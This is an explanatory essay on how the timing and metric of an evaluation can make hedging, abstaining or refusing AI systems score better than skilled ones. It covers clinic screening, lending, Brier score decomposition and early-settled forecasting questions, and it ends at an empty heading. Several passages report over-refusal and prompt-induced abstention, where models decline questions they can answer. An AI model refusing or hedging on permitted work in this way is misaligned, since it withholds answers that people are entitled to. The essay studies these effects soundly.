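# How the timing of an evaluation can make caution look like skill

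## Caution, skill and the date of an evaluation

An evaluation of an AI system compares what the system did with what happened afterwards. A forecast that a company will fail within the year can be scored once the company fails or the year ends, and a decision to approve a loan can be scored once the borrower repays or stops paying. Some outcomes take days and others take years, so the evaluator has to pick a date to calculate the score. A *snapshot evaluation* scores the system at one date, using the outcomes known by then. The *horizon* is the time between a forecast or decision and the date someone judges it, and a *settled question* is one whose outcome is known.

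The date of an evaluation matters because systems differ in how often they act. A system can earn a decent score by keeping its forecasts near the middle of the scale, declining to answer or refusing requests, even if it can barely tell good cases from bad ones. Another system may tell them apart well and still make visible mistakes. A snapshot evaluation counts only the harms and benefits that have appeared by its date. If mistakes from acting show up sooner than mistakes from holding back, the cautious system can lead at an early date and trail at a later one. If the damage from acting is slow to appear, an early evaluation instead makes the bolder system look better than it is.

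### Two assistants in a clinic

Suppose that a clinic tries out two AI assistants that read patients' records and flag the people who need a follow-up examination, and that 50 of its 1,000 patients are in the early stage of an illness. The *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the event happens, is then 5%. The cautious assistant estimates every patient's risk at 5% and flags nobody. The selective assistant estimates the risk at 40% for 100 patients and about 1% for the other 900, and flags the 100. Of those 100, 40 turn out to be ill and 60 healthy. The other 10 ill patients are among the 900 it did not flag.

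The follow-up examinations take a month. By then the clinic knows about the sixty false alarms, but it knows nothing about the missed patients, who will come back with symptoms over the next two years. The penalty points then look like this (lower is better):

| Scoring rule | After one month | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Every error costs 1 point | Cautious 0, selective 60 | Cautious 50, selective 70 |
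| A false alarm costs 1 point, a missed illness 10 | Cautious 0, selective 60 | Cautious 500, selective 160 |

In the bottom row, changing only the date reverses the ranking. In the top row, where a missed illness is treated as no worse than an unnecessary examination, the assistant that does nothing ranks higher throughout, even after every outcome is known. The ranking reverses only if a missed illness counts for more than one and a half false alarms, in which case the selective assistant loses at one month and wins at two years.

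The early result also depends on what the clinic gives credit for. By the end of the first month, the selective assistant has found forty ill people. If the clinic awards ten points for each of them and subtracts one for each false alarm, that assistant already leads 340 to zero, so the early date does it no harm. An early evaluation favours caution when the evaluator counts false alarms immediately but counts the value of finding ill people only later.

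### Ways of holding back

The cautious assistant is *hedging*, which means keeping forecasts close to the base rate, or to 50%, regardless of the case. Its forecasts still have good *calibration*, meaning that the stated probabilities match the frequencies that follow, since it gave everyone a 5% risk and 5% of them fell ill. A forecaster who knows only the base rate can be perfectly calibrated. Hedging at 50% would have failed here because far fewer than half the patients were ill. The selective assistant is calibrated too, since 40 of its 100 high-risk patients were ill, as were about 1% of the rest.

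The two differ in *resolution*, which is how far the frequency of the event differs between cases that received different forecasts. For the selective assistant, the frequencies are 40% and 1%. The cautious one gave only one forecast, so it has no such gap. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020), a theoretical paper on judging forecasts, gives the example of a forecaster who always issues the same prediction and is perfectly calibrated, but whose forecasts are useless for discriminating between outcomes. It compares this with a forecaster whose signals have the wrong sign. That forecaster is badly calibrated, but the forecasts still carry information that resolution measures and calibration misses, since a reader who noticed the error could reverse them.

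Systems that answer questions or carry out requests have other ways of holding back. *Abstention* is declining to answer because the answer is uncertain. *Refusal* is declining a request because it might cause harm, and *over-refusal* is refusing harmless requests. Researchers do not always distinguish these terms. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "abstention" for any withheld answer, whether the cause is an ambiguous query, a gap in the model's knowledge or a safety concern. For each cause, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) that made the model decline more often when added and less often when subtracted. Adding or subtracting one direction also changed how often the model declined for the other reasons. The causes are therefore distinct but connected, and a developer who tries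 to reduce over-refusal may also make the model guess more. A test that counts all non-answers together would not detect this.

Caution can be a skill. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how language models handle unanswerable questions, treats "I don't know", or an explanation of what is wrong with the question, as the desired response when no direct answer exists. But Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that simply adding an extra answer option could make models abstain. The models said they could not answer questions that they could in fact answer, and the correct answers still appeared in their reasoning traces. A model's response may be worded identically whether the question is unanswerable or the prompt caused it to abstain.

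We can tell them apart by looking at which cases the system declines. The selective assistant in the clinic makes 70 errors in 1,000 patients. Suppose it hands 100 of those patients to a doctor, which lowers its *coverage*, the share of cases in which it answers or acts, to 90%. If it picks them at random, it avoids about seven errors. If it picks patients it is likely to misjudge, it might avoid fifty. Both versions are equally cautious, but the second is better at recognizing which cases to decline.

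### Which costs appear first

Whether an early evaluation helps the cautious system depends on how long the harm from acting takes to appear and how long the harm from declining takes. Losing a benefit because the system held back counts as harm from declining.

| | Costs of declining appear early | Costs of declining appear late |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of acting appear early | No tilt from the date. Example: a quiz with immediate marking, where wrong answers and blanks both count at once | Favours the cautious system. Example: flagging patients, where false alarms surface in weeks and missed illnesses over years |
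| Costs of acting appear late | Favours the bold system. Example: lending, where a rejected customer means lost income now and a bad loan defaults years later | Little evidence for either. Example: choosing research projects, where duds and missed breakthroughs both take years to show |

"Bold" here means only that the system acts often. A lender that approves everybody and an assistant that flags nobody both have no resolution, because neither distinguishes between cases. The evaluation date favours either acting or declining, so a system with real skill, which does some of each, can score worse than one that always acts or one that always declines.

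The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening shows how evidence arrives in practice. It randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The software helped with detection and sorted examinations into those for one radiologist and those for two. The interim analysis covered the first 80,033 participants. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.1 without it, recalled 2.2% of women against 2.0%, and had the same false-positive rate of 1.5%. At that stage, an administrator who looked only at recalls would have rated the AI group slightly worse.

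The interim figures could not include the cancers that either kind of reading had missed. These appear later as interval cancers, diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported them for nearly 106,000 women who had joined by December 2022. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Chance could explain the difference, but the result was enough to establish that the AI group was not materially worse. The researchers could then also calculate sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. These later figures confirmed the early detection result. The trial did not compare a cautious system with a selective one, but it does show that the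 count of missed cancers, which matters most for that comparison, was the last to arrive.

Screening can also put the benefits first. In a second trial, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, an AI tool scored women whose mammograms had come back clear, and the researchers offered places in the trial to the top 6.9%. The design randomly assigned half the participants to an extra MRI scan and half to no scan. The protocol called for the cancers found by MRI to be reported first, while the main outcome, advanced breast cancer, needs 27 months of follow-up. An early reader therefore sees how many cancers were found before anyone can say how many advanced cancers this prevented, which is roughly the situation in the clinic that awards ten points per illness found. The same kind of task can sit in different cells of the table, depending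 on what the evaluator counts at the time.

### The lender whose loans have not yet gone bad

Lending is the standard example of boldness that looks good early. A lender that approves nearly everyone collects interest and fees from the first month, and its bad loans look just like its good ones until the borrowers stop paying, while a lender that turns people away gives up income at once. In the first year, the indiscriminate lender can beat both an overly cautious lender and one that is skilled at choosing borrowers. Software already makes many of these choices. According to *Retail Lending*, a handbook from the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic approvals or rejections.

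The delay shows up across whole banking systems. Foos, Norden and Weber (2010), in *Loan growth and riskiness of banks*, followed more than 16,000 banks in 16 countries from 1997 to 2007 and found that loan growth led to higher provisions for loan losses over the next three years. *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?* covers US banks from 1973 to 2014 and finds that the fastest-growing quarter set aside less for losses while their lending was expanding. Over the following three years, their shares underperformed those of the slowest-growing quarter by more than twelve percentage points. If investors had foreseen the losses, they would have marked the shares down in advance, so the later underperformance suggests that early judgments were too favorable.

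Fast growth is only a rough measure of indiscriminate approval, since a bank may also grow because its region is booming. The US study partly addresses this problem, because growth in assets other than loans did not lead to the same poor performance. A direct test of timing would score the same lending decisions at an early and a late date, which neither study did.

Regulators account for this delay in their rules. The CBB, Bahrain's central bank, warns that for some long-term retail loans the effects of "seasoning" (the change in default risk as a loan ages) peak several years after the loan begins, and it encourages banks to raise their default estimates in anticipation. The Basel Framework, the BIS's international banking standard, requires estimates of default risk to use at least five years of data, with a representative mix of good and bad years.

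That last condition matters even with a longer horizon, because three-year-old loans may still look sound if all three years were prosperous. The OCC cautions that a failure to question high profits may mask problems until economic conditions change. A fixed waiting period keeps an evaluation from coming too early in the life of the loans, but not from coming at a lucky point in the economy.

### Date, task length and metric

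A "short" evaluation and a "long" one may disagree for reasons unrelated to the evaluation date, because "long" sometimes describes the task. An AI agent might spend a day rewriting a program that automatic tests can mark as soon as it finishes, so the task is long but the wait for a result is short. Approving a loan takes a second, but it takes years to learn whether the decision was good. A longer task changes what the system does, because it has more steps in which to go wrong, recover or give up. Evaluating later only gives the evaluator more information about what the system has already done. An evaluator can isolate the effect of the date by scoring the same decisions again, with the same scoring rule, when more outcomes are known.

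With chatbots, the effect of a later evaluation date is hard to separate from the effect of longer use. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, argues that single-session tests capture immediate quality but little of the harm that builds over time, such as over-reliance or hardening beliefs. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends measuring at several horizons, including how well people perform unaided after a period of using AI. If both papers are right, a one-session test would make an eager chatbot look better than it is, as the first year does for the eager lender. But a study that follows users for two months also gives them two months of conversation, so if the ranking changed, the cause could be the longer exposure, the later date or both. Neither paper reports two systems changing places in a ranking.

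The *metric*, the rule that turns outcomes into a score, can also decide a ranking, whatever the date of the evaluation. In the clinic, the do-nothing assistant scored better at both dates under the rule that counted all errors alike. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on the theory of forecasting, gives an even simpler example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while the other always says 50%. Judged by calibration alone, the two are practically tied, even after a thousand days. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, puts the first forecaster ahead from the first day.

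## Arithmetic: how a score divides into calibration and resolution

The Brier score distinguishes the two rain forecasters because it measures resolution as well as calibration. But it combines both measures into one number, so a skilled forecaster with poor calibration can score worse than one with no skill. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a formula that separates them again. His formula also lets us work out which parts of a score go wrong when only a few questions have settled.

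### The Brier score

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a 70% forecast of rain, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The score is the average of these squared gaps over all forecasts, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not game. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. He proposed what statisticians now call a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is best when forecasters state their true beliefs. If an event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot control the first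 term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Someone who rightly believes the probability is 70% but says 60% to be safe therefore scores 0.01 worse on average.

If a forecaster knows only the base rate, though, the base rate is its honest forecast, and the rule gives it no reason to say anything else. In Brier's own example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The actual forecasts scored 0.095 on today's scale, which is half of Brier's original because he summed over both outcomes. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, the best possible score for a constant forecast. As Brier noted, nobody knows that frequency in advance. A forecaster who relied on a climate record of 20% would have scored 0.22.

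### Murphy's three parts

Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Take one group, in which the forecaster said P every time and the event happened in a share f of the cases. The squared gap is (1 − P)² in that share and P² in the rest, so the group's average score is

f(1 − P)² + (1 − f)P² = f(1 − f) + (P − f)²

The first term on the right is the score the group would have received if the forecaster had said exactly f. The second is the penalty for saying P instead.

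Now average over all groups, giving each a weight w equal to its share of the forecasts, and write b for the base rate. The weighted average of f is b, which allows us to rewrite the first term:

Σ w f(1 − f) = b(1 − b) − Σ w(f − b)²

This is the law of total variance, the route that Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, takes to the same result: the variation within groups equals the total variation minus the variation between groups. Putting the pieces together gives

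Brier score = b(1 − b) + Σ w(P − f)² − Σ w(f − b)²

or, in words, uncertainty plus calibration error minus resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same set. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event happens half the time. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast for each group of questions and how often the event happened in that group. (Meteorologists call it "reliability", although a lower value is better.) Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate. It is subtracted because higher resolution is better and lower scores are better.

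Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, offers a more practical reading, in which every forecast is replaced with the frequency observed in its group. The calibration error is the amount by which this correction improves the score, and the resolution is the amount by which the corrected forecasts beat a constant forecast at the base rate. Calibration error offsets resolution one for one, so the original forecasts beat the base rate only if their resolution is larger than their calibration error. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, apply the same split to a whole family of loss functions that includes squared error.

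A forecaster whose signals have the wrong sign can still have high resolution, because squaring the distance removes its direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster that is exactly wrong every time. This forecaster has the highest possible resolution, but its calibration error and Brier score are both 1.

### A thousand questions

A forecaster that always states the base rate has only one group. P, f and b are equal in that group, so the calibration error and the resolution are both zero and the score is b(1 − b). For the cautious assistant in the clinic, with a base rate of 5%, that is 0.0475. The selective assistant scores about 0.034, so it has the better Brier score once all the outcomes are known.

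A forecaster who can tell likely events from unlikely ones can still score worse than one who always gives the base rate, if their forecasts are extreme enough. For example, in a set of 1,000 questions with a base rate of 10%, the event happens 35% of the time in one group of 200 (70 cases) and 3.75% of the time in the other 800 (30 cases). One forecaster gives every question a 10% chance. A second can tell the groups apart but gives 65% to each question in the group of 200 and 3% to each of the other 800.

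| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 10% | 0.0900 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Says 65% and 3% | 0.0900 | 0.0180 | 0.0156 | 0.0924 |
| Same forecaster, corrected to 35% and 3.75% | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0156 | 0.0744 |

The second forecaster has useful information about every question but still scores worse than the one that knows only the base rate. Nearly all of its calibration error comes from the 200 questions where it said 65%. It would have scored better than the other forecaster if it had said anything between 35% and about 62% on those questions. The evaluation date doesn't affect this result, because all 1,000 outcomes are known.

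Current language models can lose to a constant forecast in this way. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) gave models the results of published biology experiments and asked how likely it was that another, hidden experiment supported a given hypothesis. By design, half the hypotheses were supported, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Over 6,000 test cases, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.288, both worse than the constant. Yet both models could distinguish supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Given one of each, Opus 5 rated the supported hypothesis more likely about 75% of the time. Its resolution was 0.050, but its calibration error was 0.079. Without that error, it would have scored about 0.20, well ahead of the constant forecast.

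### What a correction can repair

Correcting a forecaster's probabilities afterwards is called *recalibration*. The simplest method, shown in the table, replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that probability in the past. When the forecasts take many different values, practitioners usually fit a smooth curve that converts stated probabilities into corrected ones. Platt scaling, the most common choice, uses an S-shaped curve.

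The correction has to come from outcomes. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, so *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried pushing every forecast away from the middle by a fixed amount taken from earlier work. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

A small number of outcomes can be enough for this correction. Suppose a random sample of 50 of the thousand questions has settled, and we correct the second forecaster using only those. About ten come from the group where it said 65%, so the corrected figure might easily be 25% or 45% instead of 35%. Even so, its expected score on new questions is about 0.080, much better than the constant forecast's. An evaluator who ranks the two forecasters before anybody has tried such a correction penalises the second one for a fault that could mostly be corrected using the first few dozen outcomes.

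No such correction can add resolution. A recalibration curve takes only the stated probability as input, so questions that had the same forecast before will have the same forecast afterwards. The curve can merge groups of questions, which lowers resolution if their frequencies differ, but it cannot split a group into likelier and less likely cases. If a forecaster says 10% every time, the curve can only change the 10% to another number. *Pinocchio* (2026), a paper on estimating how sure language models are of their answers, found this pattern in subject areas that the estimator had not been trained on. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050, but it did not restore the estimator's lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in those areas.

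More training can improve resolution, because it can teach a model to notice things it missed before. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3, to predict the outcomes, and the best version reached a resolution of 0.079 and a Brier score of 0.177. When they trained on two areas of biology and tested on the third, the calibration carried over but the ability to rank hypotheses did not. The test sets all had the same 50% base rate, which may have made calibration unusually easy to transfer.

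Recalibration arguably does active harm. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, asked models to rate texts on qualities such as politeness and to say how confident they were that each rating was close to a human's. Recalibration often cut the calibration error from above 0.400 to below 0.030, but it also squeezed the confidence figures into a narrow band around the base rate. Wang and colleagues call this "resolution collapse", which they say leaves the figures correct but uninformative.

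Their Brier scores do not support this. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, Platt scaling improved the score for stated confidence from 0.420 to 0.215, while the gentler method they prefer improved it only to 0.251. If a model's confidence carried little information to begin with, an accurate correction will move it close to the base rate, so we should expect a narrow band of forecasts. A smooth rising curve keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it loses no information. But the *measured* resolution can collapse if the evaluator sorts forecasts into ten wide bins and the whole band falls into one of them. This makes it hard to tell from the spread of a system's forecasts whether the system is hedging or is well calibrated but has little information.

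### When few questions have settled

So far the frequencies have been exact. Early in an evaluation they are not, and this is where the date starts to matter.

Imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster that uses ten values, 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, equally often. After 50 settled questions it has about five outcomes for each value. Five outcomes can produce a frequency of 80% or 100% but never 95%, so the forecaster will appear miscalibrated however good it is. On average, the squared gap between a true probability p and the frequency in a group of n cases is p(1 − p)/n. The group's weight in the total is n/N, where N is the number of settled questions. The n cancels, and each value adds p(1 − p)/N to the measured calibration error. The spurious error is therefore about

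Σ p(1 − p) / N

with the sum running over the distinct values the forecaster uses. For the ten values the sum is 1.675. For a forecaster that always says 50%, correctly, it is 0.25. The table adds a third forecaster, which always says 60% although the base rate is 50%, and so has a genuine calibration error of 0.01.

| Expected measured calibration error | 50 settled questions | 5,000 settled questions |
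|---|---|---|
| Ten values, perfectly calibrated | 0.0335 | 0.0003 |
| Always 50%, perfectly calibrated | 0.0050 | 0.00005 |
| Always 60%, when the base rate is 50% | 0.0150 | 0.01005 |

After 50 questions, the forecaster with ten values looks nearly seven times worse calibrated than the constant 50%, though neither is actually miscalibrated. It also looks worse than the constant 60%, which is miscalibrated and has no skill, until about 143 questions have settled. The forecasts and the scoring rule stay the same throughout, so the misleading ranking comes from evaluating early, when few questions have settled. An evaluator with 5,000 settled questions in the first week would not see it. The calculation assumes that the questions that settle first are a fair sample of the rest, which may not be true when someone scores forecasts before their deadlines.

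The effect appears only if the evaluator ranks by calibration alone. The forecaster with ten values has an expected Brier score of 0.1675 at either date, compared with 0.25 and 0.26 for the two constant forecasts. The total score is unaffected because it is computed directly from the forecasts and outcomes, without estimated frequencies. Errors in the other two parts of the score must therefore cancel the spurious calibration error.

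Most of the excess in calibration error cancels against resolution. Chance scatter makes the groups look more different from one another than they are, which inflates measured resolution by the same Σ p(1 − p)/N. Estimating the base rate from the same sample lowers both resolution and uncertainty by b(1 − b)/N. For the ten-value forecaster after 50 questions, calibration error comes out 0.0335 too high, resolution 0.0285 too high and uncertainty 0.005 too low. These errors cancel in the score because resolution is subtracted. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that measured resolution can also be too low. By the same arithmetic, this would happen to a forecaster that rightly uses only the values 1% and 99%, because its groups scatter very little.

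With few outcomes, ranking by calibration favours the hedger, while ranking by resolution alone favours whichever forecaster spreads its forecasts most widely, whether or not it is informed. A forecaster that picked from the ten values at random would have a true resolution of zero, but after 50 questions its measured resolution would average about 0.045.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, checked these errors by simulation. The simulated forecaster used six values and was badly overconfident with one of them, saying 100% when the true chance was 55%. Over 100 runs of 250 forecasts, the measured calibration error and resolution were each about 0.0032 too high on average, close to what the formulas give, allowing for chance. Ferro and Fricker's correction, which estimates the scatter within each group and subtracts it, brought the average errors to about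 −0.0012 and −0.0003. The correction needs at least two outcomes in a group, so it doesn't help an early evaluator whose forecaster rarely repeats a number. Ferro and Fricker also prove that no version of the decomposition can be entirely free of bias.

The same problem affects the calibration measures used in machine learning, most of which average the absolute gap instead of the squared one. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) finds that the bias of the usual estimate grows with the ratio of bins to cases. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the bias also grows as the true error shrinks, because the estimate cannot fall below zero and so errs mostly upward when the true error is small. A small early sample therefore overstates calibration error most for the best-calibrated forecasters.

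### Three thousand questions from a betting market

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) applies the decomposition to real events. It tests six language models on 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The models saw only the question and could not search for news. On questions that settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, four Claude models from the second half of 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast at the base rate scored about 0.216, so the models beat it by only 0.024 to 0.033. The larger of two older Qwen models was indistinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller was worse.

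The margin may even overstate forecasting skill, since some of these questions settled before January 2026, when the training data of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ended. Li and colleagues also had no stronger benchmark, such as the market's own prices. But they calculated the base rate from the outcomes they were scoring, so the constant forecast relies on information that no real forecaster would have.

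The size of the margin also depends on how the questions are worded. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that a base rate means little across unrelated topics because it depends on which answer happens to come first. Suppose somebody reworded a random half of the Polymarket questions so that "yes" became "no", and the models reversed their forecasts to match. Their Brier scores would stay the same, but the base rate would move to about 50%, the constant forecast would score 0.25, and the margin would grow to roughly 0.06. The models therefore barely beat the base rate partly because Polymarket's questions are worded so that one answer is more common than the other.

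Li and colleagues describe the Claude models as converging on "the same hedged predictions". Their evidence is that the models' errors became more alike on the later questions, with the average correlation between two Claude models rising from 0.53 to 0.75. This shows that the models went wrong on the same questions, which would also happen if they all missed the same surprises. The decomposition, which Li and colleagues give for Opus without saying which version, is more informative:

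| Opus | Questions settled by the end of 2024 | Questions settled from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

A pure hedger would have a resolution of zero. Opus's resolution on the later questions is 0.034, about a sixth of the uncertainty, and calibration error cancels roughly a third of that benefit. With about 1,500 questions in each column, small-sample bias accounts for at most 0.002 of any figure. Opus can therefore tell these cases apart to some degree, but not very well.

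The Brier score is better on the later questions, although Opus was worse at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. The score improved because the outcomes were more lopsided, which lowers (improves) every forecaster's score, and because the stated probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. Someone who looked only at the total score would conclude that the model forecasts events after its training data better than events it may have read about. Since the two columns contain different questions, the comparison does not test the effect of the evaluation date.

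## Theory and simulation: forecasts scored before their deadlines

Suppose the questions in the earlier 1,000-question example all ask whether something will happen within a year. As before, 100 of them end in "yes", and 70 of those are among the 200 likelier questions. One forecaster says 10% for every question. An informed forecaster correctly says 35% for the likelier group and 3.75% for the rest.

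An evaluator who wants a result before the year is over must decide how to handle the questions on which nothing has happened yet. The evaluator can count them as "no", leave them out, or ask new questions with shorter deadlines. The first two methods can put the wrong forecaster ahead, and they are biased in opposite directions.

### Counting "not yet" as "no"

Let f be the fraction of the events that will eventually happen that have happened by the evaluation date, and assume for now that f is the same in both groups. For the constant forecaster, a share 0.1f of the questions have ended in "yes" and score 0.81 each, while the rest score 0.01 each, so its average score is 0.01 + 0.08f. The informed forecaster's average, calculated the same way, is 0.025625 + 0.04875f. When a tenth of the events have happened, the constant forecaster is ahead, with a score of 0.018 against the informed forecaster's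 0.0305. The two are level when half the events have happened, and after that the informed forecaster is ahead.

The crossing point would be one half with other numbers too. Take any group of questions to which a calibrated forecaster gives probability p. By the evaluation date the event has happened in a share fp of them, so the group's average score is

fp(1 − p)² + (1 − fp)p² = fp + (1 − 2f)p²

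Averaging over all groups gives fb + (1 − 2f)Q, where b is the base rate and Q is the average of the squared forecasts. Calibrated forecasters with higher resolution have a larger Q because their forecasts are more spread out. While f is below one half, a larger Q makes the score worse, so the early ranking of calibrated forecasters is the exact reverse of the final one.

| Brier score, counting "not yet" as "no" | 10% of events have happened | 50% | 100% |
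|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0% | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 0.1000 |
| Always says 10% | 0.0180 | 0.0500 | 0.0900 |
| Informed: 35% and 3.75% | 0.0305 | 0.0500 | 0.0744 |
| Perfect foresight: 100% and 0% | 0.0900 | 0.0500 | 0 |

A forecaster with perfect foresight comes last at the early date, with a score five times worse than that of the constant 10% forecast. It answered "yes" to 100 questions, and 90 of those answers look wrong because the events have not happened yet. If the events arrive evenly over the year, it stays last until the end of June.

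The result changes little if events in the likelier group happen sooner than the others, as they might well do. In this example, the informed forecaster takes the lead once somewhere between 45% and 55% of the likelier group's events have happened, regardless of how quickly events happen in the other group.

The columns differ only in the evaluation date. The ranking reverses because the evaluator treats a forecast for the whole year as if it were a forecast for the first few weeks. The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule, but it now rewards the best forecast of what will have happened by the evaluation date, although the forecasters were asked about the whole year.

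Online shops run into the same problem when they predict which clicks will lead to purchases. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) describes training data that record a click as "no purchase" if the customer has not bought anything by the time of collection. Some of these customers buy later, and the paper calls their clicks "fake negatives". Fake negatives can only make purchases look rarer than they are, so a model trained on them will tend to forecast too low. The paper evaluates its models later, against the true outcomes, which protects the comparison between models but not the training.

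### Scoring only the questions that have settled

A question about whether something will happen within a year can settle before the deadline only as a "yes". Leaving out the open questions seems more careful because the evaluator then uses only known outcomes, but it means that every question scored before the deadline is a "yes".

The constant forecaster now scores 0.81 and the informed one 0.574. That happens to be the right order, but the informed forecaster is ahead only because it gave higher probabilities to most of the events that happened. Other forecasters can do that without knowing anything:

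| Brier score | Settled questions only, before the deadline | All questions, after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 100% | 0 | 0.9000 |
| Always says 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Overconfident: 65% and 3% | 0.3680 | 0.0924 |
| Informed: 35% and 3.75% | 0.5737 | 0.0744 |
| Always says 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0900 |

Any constant forecast above about 24% scores better than the informed forecaster before the deadline, so hedging at 50% does well and hedging at the base rate does badly. The method favours high forecasts, rather than caution or boldness in general. If the questions asked whether a company would stay solvent all year, the only early answers would be "no" and the method would favour low forecasts. Unlike the previous method, this one does not improve gradually as events accumulate. The early scores stay about the same until the deadline, when 900 negative outcomes arrive at once.

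Real collections of questions have many different deadlines, which makes the problem milder and harder to spot. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated such a collection with 100,000 independent events. Each event had its own bell curve of possible dates and a random deadline, and a perfect forecaster gave the exact probability that the event would happen in time. Lehmann checked the forecaster's calibration at ten evenly spaced dates, using only the questions settled by each date. At every date but the last, events happened more often than the forecasts implied, so the perfect forecaster seemed to forecast too low. At the last date, when every deadline had passed, its calibration was almost exactly right.

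Lehmann also looked for the effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events for reputation points. The data, from August 2024, contained about 435,000 forecasts on 2,018 settled questions, 35 of which had deadlines still in the future. One of the 35 asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, and it was settled early only because they had already captured it. Including those 35 questions raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

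Lehmann points out that the shift had to go in that direction because all 35 events had happened by definition. Its size is also close to what simple counting implies. If about 30% of the other events happened, adding 35 that all did raises the overall share by 1.2 points. The Metaculus result is therefore most useful for showing how much a few such questions can distort calibration in practice. They made up under 2% of the sample but visibly moved the calibration curve. Lehmann did not compare forecasters with each other, so neither the simulation nor the data shows a change in ranking.

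Tests of AI forecasters can have the same bias. Researchers often use *backtests*, in which a model forecasts past events that it supposedly knows nothing about. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a model may work out the answer from the fact that someone is asking. If a dataset contains only questions that settled by January 2024, and one of them is whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer has to be "yes". They found that at least 3.8% of questions in one published dataset had settled early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial to forecast for a model that knew they had settled.

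Those shares are large enough to matter. Suppose 10% of the questions are early "yes" answers, and one model forecasts 100% on them while another forecasts 30%. Those questions alone make the first model's average Brier score better by 0.049. That is more than the 0.024 to 0.033 by which the Claude models in the Polymarket test beat the base rate.

### Shorter deadlines

The evaluator can avoid both biases by asking only questions that will have settled by the evaluation date. Here, it would ask about the period in which the first tenth of the events will happen instead of the whole year. The constant forecaster then says 1%, and the informed one says 3.5% for the likelier group and 0.375% for the rest. Their scores are 0.00990 and 0.00974, so the informed forecaster correctly ranks ahead.

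Telling the groups apart improves on the constant forecaster's score by 17% on the year-long questions, but by only 1.6% on the short ones. In Murphy's decomposition, shortening the period to a fraction f of its length multiplies resolution by f², because resolution is a squared difference between frequencies that have all been multiplied by f. Uncertainty shrinks only about in proportion to f.

With so small a gap, chance can decide the ranking. Over many reruns of the same period with the same 1,000 questions, the constant forecaster would win about 11% of the time. With year-long questions, it would almost never win. With 100 questions, it would win about 49% of the short runs and 7% of the long ones. Most of its wins in the short runs would come when no events had happened in the likelier group, so the informed forecaster's higher forecasts there gained it nothing. An evaluator would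 need roughly 15,000 short questions to be as sure of the ranking as with 1,000 year-long ones.

This kind of evaluation can easily fail to detect skill, though it doesn't favour caution. A reader who sees two nearly equal scores may conclude that the informed forecaster has no advantage. Short questions also test only short-range forecasting, and a system could be good at that but poor at judging the year as a whole.

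### Probabilities for every date

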